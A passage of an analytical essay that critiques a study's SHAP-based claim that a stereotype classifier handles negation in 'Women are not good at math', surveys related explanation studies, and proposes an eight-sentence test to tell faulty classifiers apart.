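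"Caring" and "dumb" each raise the probability of the label that Shejole and Bhattacharyya consider correct and lower the probability of the opposite label. They interpret the SHAP scores for "Women are not good at math" the same way. They conclude in the main text that the classifier "handles negations effectively", and in the appendix they credit it with "a nuanced understanding of sentence polarity".

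They also treat the classifier's high confidence as a sign of reliability. For "Mothers are caring", the classifier gave "neutral with target group" a probability of zero, and every word's score for that label was also zero. If it is just as confident that "Women are not good at math" is an anti-stereotype, it is wrong despite its high confidence.

### Why they support the wrong label

"Women are not good at math" is a stereotype because it repeats the familiar American belief that women are weak at math. Other researchers take this for granted. *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) uses the belief that men are better at mathematics as an example of a stereotype that can harm women in hiring.

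The clearest sign of trouble is the score for "not". Suppose a correct classifier gives "Women are good at math" an anti-stereotype probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.05 when "not" is added. With "good" hidden, let the probability be 0.3 whether or not "not" is visible. If the other words stay visible, the Shapley values for the anti-stereotype label are:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.3 - 0.3) + (0.05 - 0.9)\bigr] = -0.425$$

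$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.9 - 0.3) + (0.05 - 0.3)\bigr] = 0.175$$

A correct classifier could therefore give "good" a positive score for "anti-stereotype", as Shejole and Bhattacharyya's does. But it should give "not" a negative score, and theirs gives it a positive one.

The classifier probably labelled the sentence "anti-stereotype", since Shejole and Bhattacharyya describe the words as jointly contributing to that prediction. The direction of the scores alone doesn't show this. If all six words raise the probability of "anti-stereotype", the full sentence has a higher probability than a version with every word hidden, but the probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.3 and still be lower than another label's.

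The classifier may have combined "not" with "good" correctly but ignored the group. It labelled "Asians are good at math" a stereotype. The paper also gives "Commanders are sharp" and "The Japanese workers are smart" as examples of stereotypes, and "Gentlemen are dumb" and "Researchers are careless" as examples of anti-stereotypes. From enough sentences like these, a classifier could learn to label any claim of competence a stereotype and any claim of incompetence an anti-stereotype, whatever the group. It would then label "Women are not good at math" an anti-stereotype.

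### Could the conclusion still be right?

The SHAP scores support the claim that "not" influences the classifier, since the word would score about zero if the classifier ignored it. Shejole and Bhattacharyya may mean only this, but they call the attribution to "not" correct, which is a stronger claim. The scores don't establish that claim, because "not" would also score positively if the classifier used it as a shortcut for "anti-stereotype".

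The plots may also be in the wrong order. For "Mothers are caring", panel (a) is for the stereotype label and panel (b) for the anti-stereotype label according to the caption, but the text reverses them. The same appendix wrongly uses "The new teacher is Hispanic, and she has a matronly demeanor" as an example that mentions no social group. Given these mistakes, the plots for the sentence on women could be mislabelled too, although the text and caption agree on their order. If both are wrong, the classifier correctly pushed towards "stereotype", and Shejole and Bhattacharyya mistakenly praised it for pushing towards "anti-stereotype". Their code and dataset are public, so someone could retrain the classifier and check.

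The caption's description of the sentence, "stereotype statement having negation", is ambiguous. It could mean a stereotype that contains "not", which would be correct. The appendix text, however, calls the sentence a "negated stereotype" and treats "anti-stereotype" as the right answer.

A better defence is that the classifier handles negation well for the groups it was trained on, which don't include women. The dataset's list of groups gives "men" as another term for "males" but has no entry for "women". Under Shejole and Bhattacharyya's own framework, the classifier therefore shouldn't have labelled the sentence at all.

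Missing groups don't always cause errors. Asians aren't on the list either, and the classifier labelled the sentence about them correctly. It may have picked up the belief about Asians from the text used to train the underlying language model. The defence could still be true. "Mothers are not caring" would have been a better example, because mothers are in the dataset and the scores for "Mothers are caring" were already available to compare.

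The analysis has no result for "Women are good at math" to compare with, so whichever label is correct, we can't tell whether "not" changed the classifier's answer or only made it slightly more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

### Have other explanation studies examined "not"?

The other main studies that explain stereotype classifiers' decisions don't report testing the word "not". They mostly measure whether attribution methods agree with each other or with people, and neither kind of agreement shows that a classifier handles negation correctly.

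*HEARTS* scores how closely SHAP and LIME agree about a sentence. If $\phi_j$ is word $j$'s SHAP score and $\beta_j$ its LIME score, one of its measures is the cosine similarity:

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_j \phi_j \beta_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \phi_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_j^2}}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two methods give the words the same relative scores. King and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to trust the explanation. They tested this on 5,060 sentences in which one marked word decides whether the sentence is a stereotype. LIME gave that word the largest score in 64.4% of them. The average cosine similarity was 0.711 when LIME gave the marked word the largest score and 0.553 when it didn't.

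Agreement between the methods correlated much more weakly with whether the classifier's label was correct, at only 0.18. In an earlier version of *HEARTS*, the methods agreed fairly well (cosine similarity 0.765) on "Adam took the dog home to the dismay of his Chinese family", which the dataset labels a stereotype but the classifier failed to flag. The similarity was 0.996 for "Many Islam people are extremists", which the classifier labelled correctly. In that sentence, "extremists" had a SHAP score of 0.826 and "Many" only −0.066. None of the five sentences in that set of examples contains "not".

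The test with marked words would also be poorly suited to negation. It checks for a single word, but the meaning of "not good at math" depends on several words together. It also ignores whether LIME's score is positive or negative, so a classifier could pass even if the right word pushed its prediction in the wrong direction.

SHAP and LIME can even agree more closely on a classifier that uses a shortcut than on one that processes the negation. SHAP gives identical scores for the two invented classifiers used earlier to explain Shapley values, although classifier A combines "not" with "good" and classifier B relies on "not" alone. If LIME gives no weight to the copy with both words hidden, its scores match SHAP's exactly for classifier B (cosine similarity 1) but not for classifier A (about 0.94). The methods disagree about classifier A because its two words interact, as they should when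 a classifier processes a negation.

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) compared attribution methods with human judgment. They trained a BERT classifier to detect gender stereotypes and asked three people to highlight the words that made each text stereotypical. To measure the overlap between the highlighted words and each method's most influential words, they divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either. Besides SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, they tested attention weights, which reflect how much the network draws on each word as it processes the text.

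| Method | Overlap with words that at least two people highlighted | Overlap with SHAP's words |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 65.1% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | Not applicable |
| Integrated gradients | 36.5% | 95.1% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 93.3% |

SHAP, integrated gradients and attention chose nearly the same words as each other, but even the best combination of methods had only a 38.24% overlap with people's choices. Part of the gap is because people highlighted fewer words than the methods did. If people highlight two words and a method picks those two plus three more, the overlap is only 40%. People also disagreed among themselves. The words chosen by at least two of them had an average overlap of 57% with the words chosen by all three.

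"Not" was probably missing from this comparison. Jeyaraj and Delany discarded the scores for stopwords, which are common words that researchers often remove before analysing a text. They don't name the list they used, but standard English lists often include "not" and pronouns such as "he" and "she". They were surprised that the methods rarely picked out gendered pronouns, which a standard list would explain. They also analysed only stereotypes that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they would have left out any stereotype that it missed because of a "not".

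Their earlier study had a different problem. Jeyaraj and Delany (2024), in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, combined attention and SHAP into one influence score for each word:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{attention score}}{\text{SHAP value}}$$

They then analysed the three highest-scoring words in each text. As printed, the formula gives high scores to words that barely affect the output. A word with an attention score of 0.2 gets an influence of 0.5 if its SHAP value is 0.4, but 20 if its SHAP value is 0.01. A negative SHAP value makes the influence negative too, so if "not" correctly lowered the probability of "stereotype" in "Muslims are not violent", it would rank at the bottom and be left out of the analysis.

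One of that study's errors resembles what may have happened with the sentence about women. The classifier correctly labelled "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day" a stereotype, with "she", "liked" and "bake" as the top three words. But it also mistakenly gave that label to "She is outside doing yard work". It seems to have based the label on a woman doing a chore, without accounting for which chores people expect women to do.

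Nipu and colleagues give the clearest warning against relying on agreement between SHAP and LIME. The two methods gave matching results for their Bengali comments, but they conclude that this shows consistency within their artificial data, not that the classifier understands hostility towards men. They note that words such as "custody" can appear in both hostile and supportive comments. A classifier that relied on such words could mislabel a comment that defends men, just as one that relied on "violent" could mislabel a denial. They didn't examine negation separately.

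### A test with eight sentences

Testing a small set of complete sentences would be much more informative than calculating word scores for one sentence. The set would combine each group (women and men) with each attribute (good and bad at math), with and without "not". The expected labels below follow StereoDetect's definitions for the United States in 2020–21. They are based on the assumption that Americans expect men to be good at math, although the stereotype is often expressed as a comparison between men and women.

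| Sentence | Expected label |
|---|---|
| Women are good at math | Anti-stereotype |
| Women are not good at math | Stereotype |
| Women are bad at math | Stereotype |
| Women are not bad at math | Anti-stereotype (contested, could be neutral) |
| Men are good at math | Stereotype |
| Men are not good at math | Anti-stereotype (contested, could be neutral) |
| Men are bad at math | Anti-stereotype |
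| Men are not bad at math | Stereotype (contested, could be neutral) |

The labels for "Women are not bad at math" and "Men are not good at math" are contested because a speaker might only be rejecting a generalization. "Men are not bad at math" may be too weak a claim to count as a stereotype. But each contested sentence has a label that would clearly be wrong. For example, "Men are not good at math" might be an anti-stereotype or neutral, but it isn't a stereotype.

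Four kinds of faulty classifier would produce different patterns. One ignores "not" but is otherwise correct. Another labels every sentence containing "not" as an anti-stereotype. A third handles "not" correctly but labels sentences as if society expected everyone to be good at math. The last also handles "not" correctly but labels any criticism of a group as a stereotype. In the table, S stands for stereotype, A for anti-stereotype, and bold marks an error.

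| Sentence | Ignores "not" | Treats "not" as anti-stereotype | Expects competence from everyone | Treats criticism as a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women are good at math | A | A | **S** | A |
| Women are not good at math | **A** | **A** | **A** | S |
| Women are bad at math | S | S | **A** | S |
| Women are not bad at math | **S** | A | **S** | A |
| Men are good at math | S | S | S | **A** |
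| Men are not good at math | **S** | A | A | **S** |
| Men are bad at math | A | A | A | **S** |
| Men are not bad at math | **A** | **A** | S | **A** |

Three of the four would label "Women are not good at math" an anti-stereotype, so the result in Shejole and Bhattacharyya's paper can't distinguish between them. Testing "Women are good at math" and "Women are not bad at math" could. A classifier that ignores "not" would label the first an anti-stereotype and the second a stereotype. One that treats "not" as a sign of an anti-stereotype would label both anti-stereotypes, and one that expects competence from everyone would label both stereotypes.

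The total number correct could be misleading. The classifier that treats "not" as a sign of an anti-stereotype gets six of the eight sentences right, more than any of the other three, even though it doesn't identify what "not" applies to. The sentences about men matter too, because a classifier that treats criticism as a stereotype gets all four sentences about women right.

The probabilities could reveal smaller effects that don't change the label. Let $p$ be the probability of "stereotype". A simple measure is the effect of "not" for women minus its effect for men:

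$$D = \bigl[p(\text{women, not good}) - p(\text{women, good})\bigr] - \bigl[p(\text{men, not good}) - p(\text{men, good})\bigr]$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, $D$ is 2 for a correct classifier, because "not" raises the probability for women and lowers it for men. $D$ is 1 for the classifier that treats "not" as a sign of an anti-stereotype and 0 for the other three. Every input is an ordinary sentence, so the result doesn't depend on how a classifier responds to masked words.

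A low score could still come from poor handling of negation or from missing knowledge about women, because StereoDetect covers men but not women. Repeating the test with "schoolgirls" and "schoolboys", which are both in the dataset, would help separate these causes. If the classifier got those sentences right but failed on "women", the missing group would be a much more plausible explanation.

A perfect score wouldn't be conclusive either, because a classifier could get all eight sentences right by labeling anything unfavorable to women or favorable to men as a stereotype, whatever the skill. Replacing "math" with "reading" would reveal this, since most American adults in Chestnut and Markman's experiment thought girls had the advantage in verbal ability. "Schoolgirls are not good at reading" should therefore be labeled an anti-stereotype, even though "Schoolgirls are not good at math" is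 a stereotype.
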